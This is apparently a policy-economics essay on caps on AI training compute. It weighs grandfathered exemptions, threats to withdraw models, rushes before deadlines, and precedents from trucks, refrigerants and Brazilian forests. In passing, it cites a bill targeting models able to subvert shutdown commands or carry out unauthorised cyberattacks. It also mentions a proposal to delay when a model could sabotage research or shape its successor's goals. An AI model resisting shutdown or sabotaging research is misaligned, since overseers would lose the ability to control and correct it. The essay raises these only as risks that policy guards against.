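A widely used AI model is like a house on the plain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that withdrawing Larkfield's model would cost its users $30 billion in disruption, while leaving it in service would cause $20 billion of expected harm. Society would avoid both the disruption and the harm if Larkfield believed the threat and never trained the model. But once the model is in use, withdrawing it costs $10 billion more than leaving it in service. Larkfield can work this out in advance, so it expects the model to stay in service and trains it.

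If the expected harm were $40 billion, the government would withdraw the model, so Larkfield would have reason to believe the threat. The threat of rollback is therefore most credible for models that are plainly dangerous or have few users. It is least credible for popular models whose dangers experts dispute, and many exempt models would probably be like this.

Kydland and Prescott note that people build on the flood plain only because no law forbids it. The equivalent law for AI would ban the training run itself, for instance by applying the cap provisionally from the day the agreement is signed. Governments would then have no finished model to withdraw.

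A government could also be tempted to withdraw an exemption it had promised to keep. Kydland and Prescott's second example is patents. Once an inventor has produced something new, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Similarly, a government might promise developers a permanent exemption to win their support for a cap, then want to take it back once the treaty was in force. Developers might therefore see some chance of losing the exemption even under a treaty that ruled this out.

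### Whether old investments deserve protection

The dispute over exemptions is much older than AI. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) argued that the risk of a change in the law resembles other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) illustrates this with floods. If the government pays half of all flood losses, people ignore that half when they decide how much to build, so they build too much. Likewise, a firm that expects to be exempt from a future ban on a dangerous product will make too much of it. Without an exemption, the more likely a product is to prove harmful, the more the prospect of a ban discourages investment in it.

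An exemption can even leave a firm better off than if the government had never changed the law. Kaplow notes that a product ban covering only new manufacturers protects the existing ones from competition. A compute cap would protect the owners of exempt models in the same way.

The case for exemptions rests on the cost of undoing what people have already done. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the example of a factory with an old safety device. A better device would cost $22,000 and reduce expected harm by $27,000, but the changeover would cost another $8,000. The total of $30,000 is more than the benefit, so the factory should keep the old device. If the changeover cost only $1,000, the factory should switch.

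For an AI model, the changeover cost is what users spend to switch to a model within the cap. That might be very little for someone who drafts letters with a chatbot, and a great deal for a hospital that has built its records system around one model.

In Shavell's example, the factory already exists. When firms can choose when to start, some will enter early to gain exempt status, and Shavell concludes that governments should grant fewer exemptions than the simple comparison suggests. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger model firms that expect to receive pollution or fishing rights in proportion to their past output. The firms overproduce before the scheme begins, which can leave the environment much worse off than if there were no regulation.

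Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, suggests keeping firms unsure which past behaviour will earn them rights. A backdated cutoff keeps them unsure the first time, but firms that have seen several will start to anticipate them, so governments would have to keep changing the criteria unpredictably. Firms might also lobby for criteria that favour them. Nash adds that those who benefit from an allocation scheme have reason to keep it going. Owners of exempt models would thus have a motive to oppose rollback, and could use the models' earnings to fund their opposition.

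### Adding rollback to the decision rule

Under the earlier rule, rushing pays when e × V is greater than C. Rollback adds two quantities. Let *r* be the chance, in the developer's opinion, that governments will withdraw the exempt model, and let *W* be what the developer earns from it before they do. Rushing now pays when

e × [(1 − r)V + rW] > C

The part in square brackets is the average value of an exempt model. The developer gets V if the exemption lasts and W if it doesn't. The table uses the earlier values of e = 0.8, V = $10 billion and C = $1 billion, and sets W = $2 billion.

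| Chance of rollback (r) | Average value of an exempt model | Expected return from rushing | Expected profit after paying C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| 0.5 | $6 billion | $4.8 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 0.9 | $2.8 billion | $2.24 billion | $1.24 billion |
| 1 | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

Rushing is profitable in every row. Even if Larkfield is certain that governments will withdraw its model, it expects to earn $1.6 billion by spending $1 billion.

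The threat can work only if W is less than C ÷ e, which here is $1.25 billion. Below that level, Larkfield will hold back if

r > (V − C ÷ e) ÷ (V − W)

If W is $1 billion, r must be above 97%. Even if Larkfield could earn nothing before the withdrawal, r would have to be above 87.5%, so a threat that developers only half believe would not stop them.

Governments therefore have to limit early gains as well. If the $10 billion came in evenly over the year in which, by the earlier estimate, Larkfield's model stays ahead of models within the cap, the company would earn $1.25 billion in about six and a half weeks. Rollback would have to come sooner than that, unless the treaty kept the model out of use or took some of the earnings. A 50% levy would cut W from $2 billion to $1 billion. Kaplow warns that taxing such windfalls discourages investment, but this levy would be meant to discourage investment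 in training runs above the cap.

A lower chance of exemption also helps deter rushing. In the earlier example, e was 0.4 with a cutoff at signature. If rollback were certain, the expected return would then fall to 0.4 × $2 billion = $0.8 billion, which is less than the cost of rushing. Combining the two measures could therefore deter rushing even when rollback alone would not.

Compensation would have the opposite effect, because it counts as part of W. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could seize private property such as AI chips for public purposes if it paid appropriate compensation. If a court applied the same principle to exempt models and awarded Larkfield $1.25 billion, the company would break even by rushing, even though it was certain to lose the model and had sold no access to it.

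Companies seem to act on the odds that a rule will apply to them. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, studied coal-fired power plants during a legal challenge to an American clean-air rule, when some plants were more likely than others to have to comply. Plants with a lower chance of regulation installed fewer of the most capital-intensive pollution controls. After a court decided to enforce the rule, many of them switched to those controls. Dorsey estimates that the uncertainty raised the cost of compliance by $386 million.

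### Oil wells and forests under threat of seizure

Owners invest less in property that may be seized, but they also have reason to use up what they already have. Bohn and Deacon measured both effects across countries in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (1997, final version 2000).

The risk of seizure can be treated as a higher interest rate. At 5% interest, $100 due next year is worth about $95 today. With a one-in-five chance that someone seizes the money first, it is worth only about $76. An owner who discounts the future this heavily is less willing to pay for a project that takes years to earn back its cost, or to leave a tree standing.

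Bohn and Deacon built an index of how secure ownership was in each country, based on its type of government and its record of political violence and instability. They weighted these features by how strongly each was linked to investment across the economy. The table shows the change that went with an increase in the index of one standard deviation, a measure of how much observations typically vary.

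| Outcome | Change when ownership is more secure |
|---|---|
| Oil wells drilled each year | 46% more |
| Oil produced, relative to reserves | 25% more |
| Change in forest area over five years | 2.32 percentage points more growth, or less loss |

The forest figure is about half the average change in the countries studied. Insecure ownership was thus associated with slower use of oil but faster use of forests. Bohn and Deacon attribute the difference to upfront costs. An oil company has to pay for exploration, wells and equipment before it can sell anything, whereas people can clear a forest with little more than labour.

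Where the wells already exist, the second effect can outweigh the first. When Bohn and Deacon examined each of 25 countries over time, oil production in Iran, Iraq and Oman sped up as ownership became less secure. Four other countries showed the opposite pattern, and the remaining 18 showed no clear one. The forest result is less certain than the oil results because it covers one five-year period in 71 countries and was no longer statistically significant under a method that gives less weight to extreme cases. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, still found the evidence mixed on whether such risk speeds up extraction.

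As with drilling for oil, most of the expense of training a large model comes before any revenue, so the threat could discourage Larkfield from starting a run if the company believes it beforehand. Once the model is finished, the money is already spent, and the threat gives Larkfield a reason to sell as much access as possible before the withdrawal. If governments announced the withdrawal only after developers had finished their models, they would speed up the use of those models without preventing any training.

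Upkeep might also decline. Bohn and Deacon's model predicts that owners who might lose their land replant less of it after felling trees. Larkfield would likewise have less reason to pay to find and fix faults in an AI model it expected to lose, even as more people used it.

### Making a model hard to withdraw

Selling access quickly raises W. It can also lower r, because each new user adds to the disruption that withdrawal would cause. Larkfield might cut its prices, sign long contracts and look for customers whom governments would hesitate to cut off, such as hospitals, banks and public agencies. Officials who used the model every day might argue for keeping it.

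Releasing a model's weights would weaken the threat of withdrawal further, because governments could not recall every copy. The MIRI draft lets existing models stay in use partly for this reason.

Releasing a model normally costs its developer sales, because customers can run it without paying and rivals can copy it. The threat of withdrawal reduces that cost. If governments are certain to withdraw Larkfield's model next week, releasing it today sacrifices only a week of revenue. Larkfield might release it to keep customers for its other services, or because it believes the model should stay available. It could also threaten to release it to bargain for a longer exemption.

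Governments could forbid the release of models above the expected ceiling as soon as they announced rollback. They would need national laws for this, since the treaty would not yet be in force. A developer in a country without such a law could still release its weights.

Withdrawing a released model would then mean controlling what people run on their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of models, as well as their training, would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. The draft allows 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Together these have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A ban on using such a model would therefore be hard to enforce without monitoring much smaller groups of chips.

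### Brazil forgives old clearings

Brazil has abandoned much of the land restoration that its own law required. Its Forest Code makes rural landowners keep part of their property under native vegetation, up to 80% in the Amazon forest and 20% in most of the country. Owners who had cleared too much were supposed to restore the vegetation, but many never did, and whole farming districts came to depend on the cleared land.

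Congress rewrote the code in 2012 after pressure from farmers. Landowners who had cleared land illegally before 22 July 2008 could avoid fines by registering their property and joining a programme to bring it into line with the law. The new code also excused small properties from restoring much of the missing forest. In 2014 Britaldo Soares-Filho and colleagues estimated in *Science* that these changes had reduced the area owners had to restore from 50 million hectares to 21 million.

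The 2008 date was too old to cause a rush to clear land, but Soares-Filho and colleagues warned that the amnesty could make people think that the authorities were unlikely to prosecute illegal clearing and that future reforms might forgive it too.

The evidence on what landowners expected is indirect. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose by about 29% in the year to July 2013 and fell the following year, but many things besides the amnesty affect clearing. In a 2017 study, Andrea Azevedo and colleagues used maps and interviews from the states of Pará and Mato Grosso. They found that properties in the state land registries at first had less deforestation than unregistered ones, but the difference shrank over time. Only 6% of registered producers said they had taken steps to restore illegally cleared land.

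Some of these owners may have been waiting for another amnesty. Others may not have replanted because it cost money and nobody made them do it. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that full compliance brought landowners few economic benefits, which is consistent with both explanations.

Under a compute cap, forgiving one group of models could weaken threats against the next. Kaplow argues that if a government keeps promising one policy and delivering another, people will eventually expect what it delivers. If governments let Larkfield keep a model they had promised to withdraw, developers would lower their estimate of r the next time governments tightened the cap.

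### Devices that could make the threat credible

Kaplow mentions that a government can bind itself to a policy through formal institutions, such as a constitutional rule or a law that limits an agency's discretion, or through a norm strong enough that breaking the policy looks improper. No such norm exists for withdrawing AI models, so a treaty would have to depend mainly on formal rules.

The simplest way to make the threat believable is automatic expiry, under which every exemption ends on a fixed date unless governments agree to extend it. This would matter a great deal under the MIRI draft, because its council can take new decisions only if the United States and China both agree. Either country could therefore block the withdrawal of a permanent exemption, whereas automatic expiry would let either one end an exemption by refusing to extend it.

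Expiry dates have a mixed record. The American assault weapons ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, but Congress acted when a deadline threatened Boeing's unfinished aircraft. The United States and China might also agree to extend the exemptions if each had a valuable model to protect. Expiry therefore works best when at least one of the two countries fears the other's models more than it values its own.

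Larkfield could back its promise with a deposit, paid to a neutral body before it used its exempt model and returned once inspectors confirmed that the model was out of service. To make withdrawal worthwhile, the deposit would have to exceed what Larkfield could still earn by keeping the model in use, which is V − W, or $8 billion in the example. At 5% interest, tying up that much money would cost $400 million a year. Larkfield would also lose the deposit if it released the weights, which would make release much less attractive.

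A deposit gives the company a reason to comply, but the government may still choose not to enforce the deadline. The treaty could require that the deposit go to the other country if the model were still running after the deadline. That country would then have a financial reason to object to a delay, though it might also hope for one so that it could collect the money.

Licences could reduce the cost of withdrawal itself. Governments could allow the use of an exempt model only if its owner agreed to withdraw it on a set date without compensation. The licence could also limit the number of users, keep the weights in approved data centres, and require hospitals and other essential services to have a replacement ready. In the flood-plain example, such conditions might reduce the disruption from $30 billion to $10 billion. If the expected harm stayed at $20 billion, governments would then do better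 to carry out the threat. Limiting the number of users would also lower W.

This device seems the most promising, because it changes the government's choice at the moment of withdrawal instead of relying on its resolve. The government would still need to enforce it from the first day, before the model had enough users who would oppose its withdrawal. Larkfield would also press for looser conditions, and each concession would make the model harder to withdraw.

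States could also enforce rollback on each other. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Governments will evidently give up expensive weapons when their rivals do the same. The United States and China could withdraw their exempt models in matched groups, so that neither had to go first.

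Those precedents give more reason to believe that a government would act than that it could check compliance. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a missile, but they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of a model. Millions of people also use the models at work, so withdrawing them would disrupt daily life in a way that dismantling warheads did not.

Partial withdrawal would be easier to carry out. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, a federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Users would lose less than if the whole model disappeared, so the threat would be more believable. But Larkfield would keep most of the model's commercial value, and so most of its reason to rush. The bill's penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, would deter people from breaking its prohibitions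 but would not make a government more willing to withdraw a popular model that its owner had trained legally.

### What rollback could cost

Even if everyone believed the threat, it might not be worth making, because withdrawing useful models would deprive people of their help in medicine, research and ordinary work. Scher and colleagues let existing models stay in service partly to preserve economically valuable uses. A rollback under their low ceiling would remove dozens of models, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would put far fewer at risk.

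Users would also find it hard to protect themselves against the loss. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that insurance against changes in the law is largely unavailable, mainly because such changes cause losses to many people at once. Shavell therefore favours milder changes than would otherwise be efficient. Kaplow is less concerned about large companies, whose many shareholders can each bear a small part of the loss. This reasoning applies better to Larkfield than to a small firm whose only product is built on Larkfield's model.

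Some governments might refuse to sign. Rollback would be worst for the country with the most exempt models, and a permanent exemption would be worst for the country with the fewest. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental policy, finds that exemptions for existing users remove their incentive to prepare for regulation but may sometimes be the only possible mechanism. If the United States would not join a cap unless its companies kept their models, insisting on rollback could result in no cap.

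The threat would also encourage developers to hide their models. Larkfield gains by registering its model if the exemption is permanent, but if rollback is certain, registration puts the model on a list for withdrawal. Larkfield could secretly keep a copy on a portable drive. It could not easily serve millions of customers from a secret data centre, but it could use the copy for its own research or to generate training data for smaller models. Inspectors would know less about which models existed.

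Governments could reward honest registration with a period of paid use before withdrawal. But those earnings are part of W, and in Larkfield's case anything above $1.25 billion would make rushing profitable.

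## Sudden cutoff or gradual reduction

Larkfield faces a sudden cap, which applies its final limit from the day it takes effect. Governments could instead tighten a cap gradually, which would give developers more time to adapt but also more deadlines to race against. A stepped cap starts high and falls on dates fixed in advance. A conditional cap also starts high, but falls only if AI models fail agreed tests.

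### A cap that falls in two steps

Suppose a cap starts at 10²⁷ FLOP in month 24, then falls to 10²⁶ in month 36 and 10²⁵ in month 48. Any model that was lawful when its developer finished it stays exempt. The table compares this schedule with a sudden cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in month 24. Suppose also that Larkfield learns of the schedule in month 9 and runs its 100,000 H100s at half their peak speed, and that methods in its field improve threefold a year. The lead is the time from the deadline until a rival could start training an equally good model within the cap.

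| Deadline | New cap (FLOP) | Larkfield's best run before it (FLOP) | Training time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped cap, month 24 | 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 months | None |
| Stepped cap, month 36 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 7.7 months | 43 months |
| Stepped cap, month 48 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 23 days | 24 months |
| Sudden cap, month 24 | 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 months | 43 months |

The stepped cap creates three deadlines instead of one. The first does little harm, because Larkfield's planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is within the limit and Larkfield would gain nothing from a larger one. Better methods would let rivals match the larger model with 10²⁷ FLOP before month 24.

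Larkfield gains as much from the second deadline as from the only deadline under the sudden cap. Its lead lasts 43 months because the cap falls again before rivals can catch up. The model is also better because Larkfield starts training it 15 months later. Matching it with the methods available in month 13 would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times the compute of the best run under the sudden cap.

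The third deadline matters mainly to developers that missed the second. Larkfield's model from month 48 would still be weaker than the exempt model it finished in month 36.

A smoother decline would reduce last-minute pressure. If the cap fell a little every day, at the same rate of tenfold a year, a developer that finished a week late would have to train with only about 4% less compute, so it would have less reason to skip a safety check to save a day. But developers would still benefit from finishing early, because a model trained at today's limit would have ten times the compute allowed a year later.

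Governments could remove most of the reward for racing by setting one early cutoff date for the whole schedule. A developer that lawfully trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in month 30 would then have to withdraw it in month 36. That would recreate the flood-plain problem, because people would already be using the model.

### Why economists favour phasing in

Firms usually pay more to change quickly. Suppose replacing *x*% of an industry's equipment in one year costs *x*² million dollars. Replacing all of it in one year would cost $10 billion. Spreading the work evenly over two years would cost $5 billion, and over four years $2.5 billion.

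Roberton Williams (2010), in *Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy*, showed that such adjustment costs are a strong reason to phase in a limit on the quantity of pollution, but not a pollution tax, which in many cases should start high and then fall. Pollution cuts should grow over time under either policy, but a constant or falling tax can achieve this.

The argument against phasing in a limit is that firms can use the extra time to act before it applies, as top earners did when Britain gave them a year's notice of its 50% tax rate. Sales records are a better guide than theory to whether gradual limits on equipment and chemicals have had this effect.

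### Trucks bought before cleaner engines

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted strict limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new heavy-truck engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The agency expected the limits to add $3,230 to the price of a truck, while manufacturers and analysts predicted $7,000 to $10,000. Older trucks stayed legal, so a trucking company could avoid the cost by buying early.

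*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) looked for a rush in monthly truck sales from 1991 to 2015. It predicted each month's sales from the oil price, the size of the economy, the season and the year. In the seven months before the standards took effect, companies bought 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than predicted, compared with ordinary sales of about 14,400 a month. In the seven months after, they bought 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month than predicted. The increase and the decrease were statistically indistinguishable in size, so companies appear to have bought trucks earlier without buying more overall.

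The size of the rush is less certain than its direction, because oil prices swung sharply in those months and the estimated excess ranged from 2,200 trucks a month using a five-month window to 7,400 using a six-month one.

Truck buyers had six years' notice of the rule but waited until the last months. In the study's model, they waited because a truck bought years ahead wears out years sooner, so it spends less of its life earning the higher freight rates that follow the rule. AI developers have a similar reason to wait, because their methods keep improving. Longer notice therefore adds less to a surge than one might expect, unless developers use the time to install more chips.

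Other deadlines for truck engines seem to have caused rushes too. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that American and Canadian truck production rose by 20–23% in the six months before an earlier engine deadline. The dealers' association NADA reports that orders rose sharply around 2009, before standards tightened again in 2010. It also cites a survey estimate of 104,077 extra purchases before the 2007 standards, more than three times what the monthly sales figures suggest. Dealers have an interest in showing that regulation disrupts their market.

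Environmental groups have the opposite interest. Three of them commissioned a study from the consultancy ERM (2022), which found no evidence that rushes before the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 rules had affected manufacturing jobs. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys* quotes an industry analyst, Kenny Vieth, who rejected the study's conclusions about sales as well. ERM used cars and light trucks as a comparison group, which Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had decided against because sales of light vehicles respond differently to oil prices and the economy. ERM's result is therefore weak evidence against a rush in 2007.

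Heavy Duty Trucking notes that buyers did not rush to buy older trucks before the 2014 rule, since the newer ones saved fuel. The newer trucks were good substitutes for the older ones, as the legal near-copies were for banned rifles.

### Refrigerants and the years that set the quotas

Costello and Grainger's model predicts that firms will overproduce when their allowances depend on past output, and limits on refrigerants offer some evidence on whether they do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, from 1986 levels.

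World production of the two main CFCs fell by 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, then rose by 6.2% a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) tested whether producers were trying to secure a higher baseline. It modelled the United States and the rest of the world as two players that chose their output in response to each other, and allowed for economic growth and oil prices. It concluded that strategic behaviour had raised total production.

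The evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only five years of negotiations and treats many countries as one player. The main producers also opposed any regulation until late 1986, so some may have expanded because they expected to avoid a limit rather than because they expected to gain from one.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many older refrigerants but are powerful greenhouse gases. The European Union introduced HFC quotas in 2015, under a schedule that cuts sales to 21% of their earlier level by 2030. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) reports that bulk imports of fluorinated gases rose by 90% in the year before the quotas began. The amount of HFCs that companies placed on the market rose by 61%, most probably because they were stockpiling.

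HFC supply then fell by 29% in 2015, according to Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%*. Many experts had predicted that prices would rise, and *EU*, a news item from the International Institute of Refrigeration, links the fact that they didn't to the stockpile. Companies had in effect softened the first step by stockpiling.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs worldwide. For China and many other developing countries, it set the baseline using HFC use in 2020–2022, which was still in the future. The UN Environment Programme's *Annex F* defines the baseline as average HFC use in those years plus 65% of the baseline for an older group of refrigerants. These countries had to freeze their use at the baseline in 2024 and must cut it by 10% in 2029, with further cuts until 2045.

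CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), a trade magazine article, reports that some Chinese producers sped up new HFC plants to have them ready before the baseline years and compete for quotas. In 2019 the industry added capacity for 170,000 tonnes a year of the three main gases. China later restricted new plants, but IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* notes that the rule exempted projects with approved environmental assessments.

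China's limit turned out to be loose. *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, from the Environmental Investigation Agency UK, puts the country's 2023 consumption at 85% of its baseline. Even after the 10% cut in 2029, China could use about 6% more than it did in 2023. Nobody has shown how much of this slack came from a rush, since the formula's allowance for older refrigerants also raised the baseline. The amendment may still be well worth having, since UNEP projects it will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050.

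A cap on the size of each training run avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. The problem would remain under a treaty that limited each country's total training compute to a share of its use in baseline years, especially if, as with the Kigali Amendment, those years were still in the future when the treaty was agreed.

### What a training cap would make people adjust

The usual argument for phasing in a limit, that companies need time to adapt, is much weaker for AI. Truck makers had to design cleaner engines, and refrigerant users needed other gases and equipment, but an AI developer can comply with a training cap by not starting a run. Its existing models stay in service if the treaty exempts them, and it can move its chips to serving customers.

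Some losses would remain. Larkfield might have paid for fast chip-to-chip connections that only very large training runs need, hired specialists in such runs, and promised investors a new model. These losses are small compared with the dangers the cap's advocates fear. Delay would also let developers train more of the models the final limit forbids.

Governments have more to adjust than companies do, because they need inspectors, secure facilities and records of where chips are. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path to their full agreement for this reason, but they warn that moving chips into monitored facilities in stages would give states more chances to hide some. For example, if the first stage covered only clusters above 10,000 chips, a state could split a cluster of 100,000 into eleven smaller ones and move some of them before the next stage. They also warn that a long delay could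 let AI hardware spread too widely to monitor reliably.

A single country could move faster. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could already slow its own companies with little setup time, though preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. The paper, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests starting with a temporary halt to improvements in the most capable models, then moving to more flexible rules.

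A limit that starts strict and later loosens reverses the usual phase-in, giving developers no reason to rush before each change and some reason to wait. They could still rush before the initial halt, so governments would need to impose it with little warning. When governments relaxed the limit, they would also have to manage the overhang of unused chips and better methods.

### Tightening only after failed tests

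A conditional cap makes sense if people disagree about how dangerous the next models will be. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes such a policy for automated AI research. Governments would set risk thresholds in advance and, if AI crossed one, encourage companies to move resources from the risky research to other uses. Lifland and colleagues similarly want governments to measure AI abilities and adjust the limits based on the results.

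Larkfield would then have to estimate the chance, *p*, that the cap will tighten. If the exemption is worth nothing otherwise, rushing pays when

p × e × V > C

With *e* = 0.8, V = $10 billion and C = $1 billion, *p* only has to exceed 12.5%. A conditional cap can therefore cause a rush even when developers expect the tests to go well.

A schedule that lowers the compute cap when a model fails a test has one advantage over other schedules. Because governments agree on the lower limit beforehand, it can take effect on the day a model fails, with no further negotiations for developers to exploit. Developers may still predict the result from their own tests.

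The exemption could also distort the testing. Once Larkfield had finished a large model, it would profit if another company's model failed and the cap was then lowered, because rivals could no longer train a model to match its own. A company still planning a large run would want every model to pass. Independent testers would reduce both problems. The treaty should at least deny an exemption to the model that failed.

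### A cap on the share of compute

Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, illustrate their proposed cap on capabilities research with a company that cuts this work from 64% to 19% of its compute and moves most of the freed compute to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

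This rule doesn't ban any model outright, so a model finished before the rule takes effect has a head start but no lasting legal advantage. If Larkfield could use only 15,000 of its 100,000 chips for development, its planned run would take about 26 months instead of under four, even if it stopped all its experiments. A company with a million chips could finish the same run in 78 days using the same 15% share. Companies with few chips relative to the run they want therefore gain the most from rushing.

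Developers would also bring experiments forward. At 15% of compute, research would take more than four months to use the chip-hours it uses in one month at 64%. But a company that finished an experiment a day late would lose only a little, whereas under a run-size cap a company can lose its whole exemption by finishing a day late.

The rule gives developers no reason to inflate their past compute use, because the limit depends on current use. But they could raise the limit by expanding. For every 85 chips Larkfield added for customers, it could use 15 more for research.

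### Models that must age before use in research

Lifland and colleagues also suggest barring companies from using a model for AI research until some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. They want to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and to delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days.

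The rule makes it valuable to finish a model early, but that value doesn't suddenly drop at any date. Suppose the rule begins in month 24. A model that Larkfield finished in month 15 would already be old enough. One finished in month 22 could be used for research for two months, then not again until month 31. One finished in month 26 would have to wait until month 35. Each day saved in training brings research use forward by a day, including for every later model.

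Larkfield would thus have a lasting reason to declare its models finished as soon as possible, perhaps before it had done enough safety training. If any further training restarted the nine-month wait, Larkfield would lose nine months of research use whenever it retrained a model to repair a dangerous fault. But if further training never restarted the wait, Larkfield could register a rough model early and keep improving it, and the model in use after nine months would be much newer than its registration date. Governments could instead allow a small, fixed amount of further training, as the MIRI draft does for existing models, and restart the wait only when a developer exceeded that amount.
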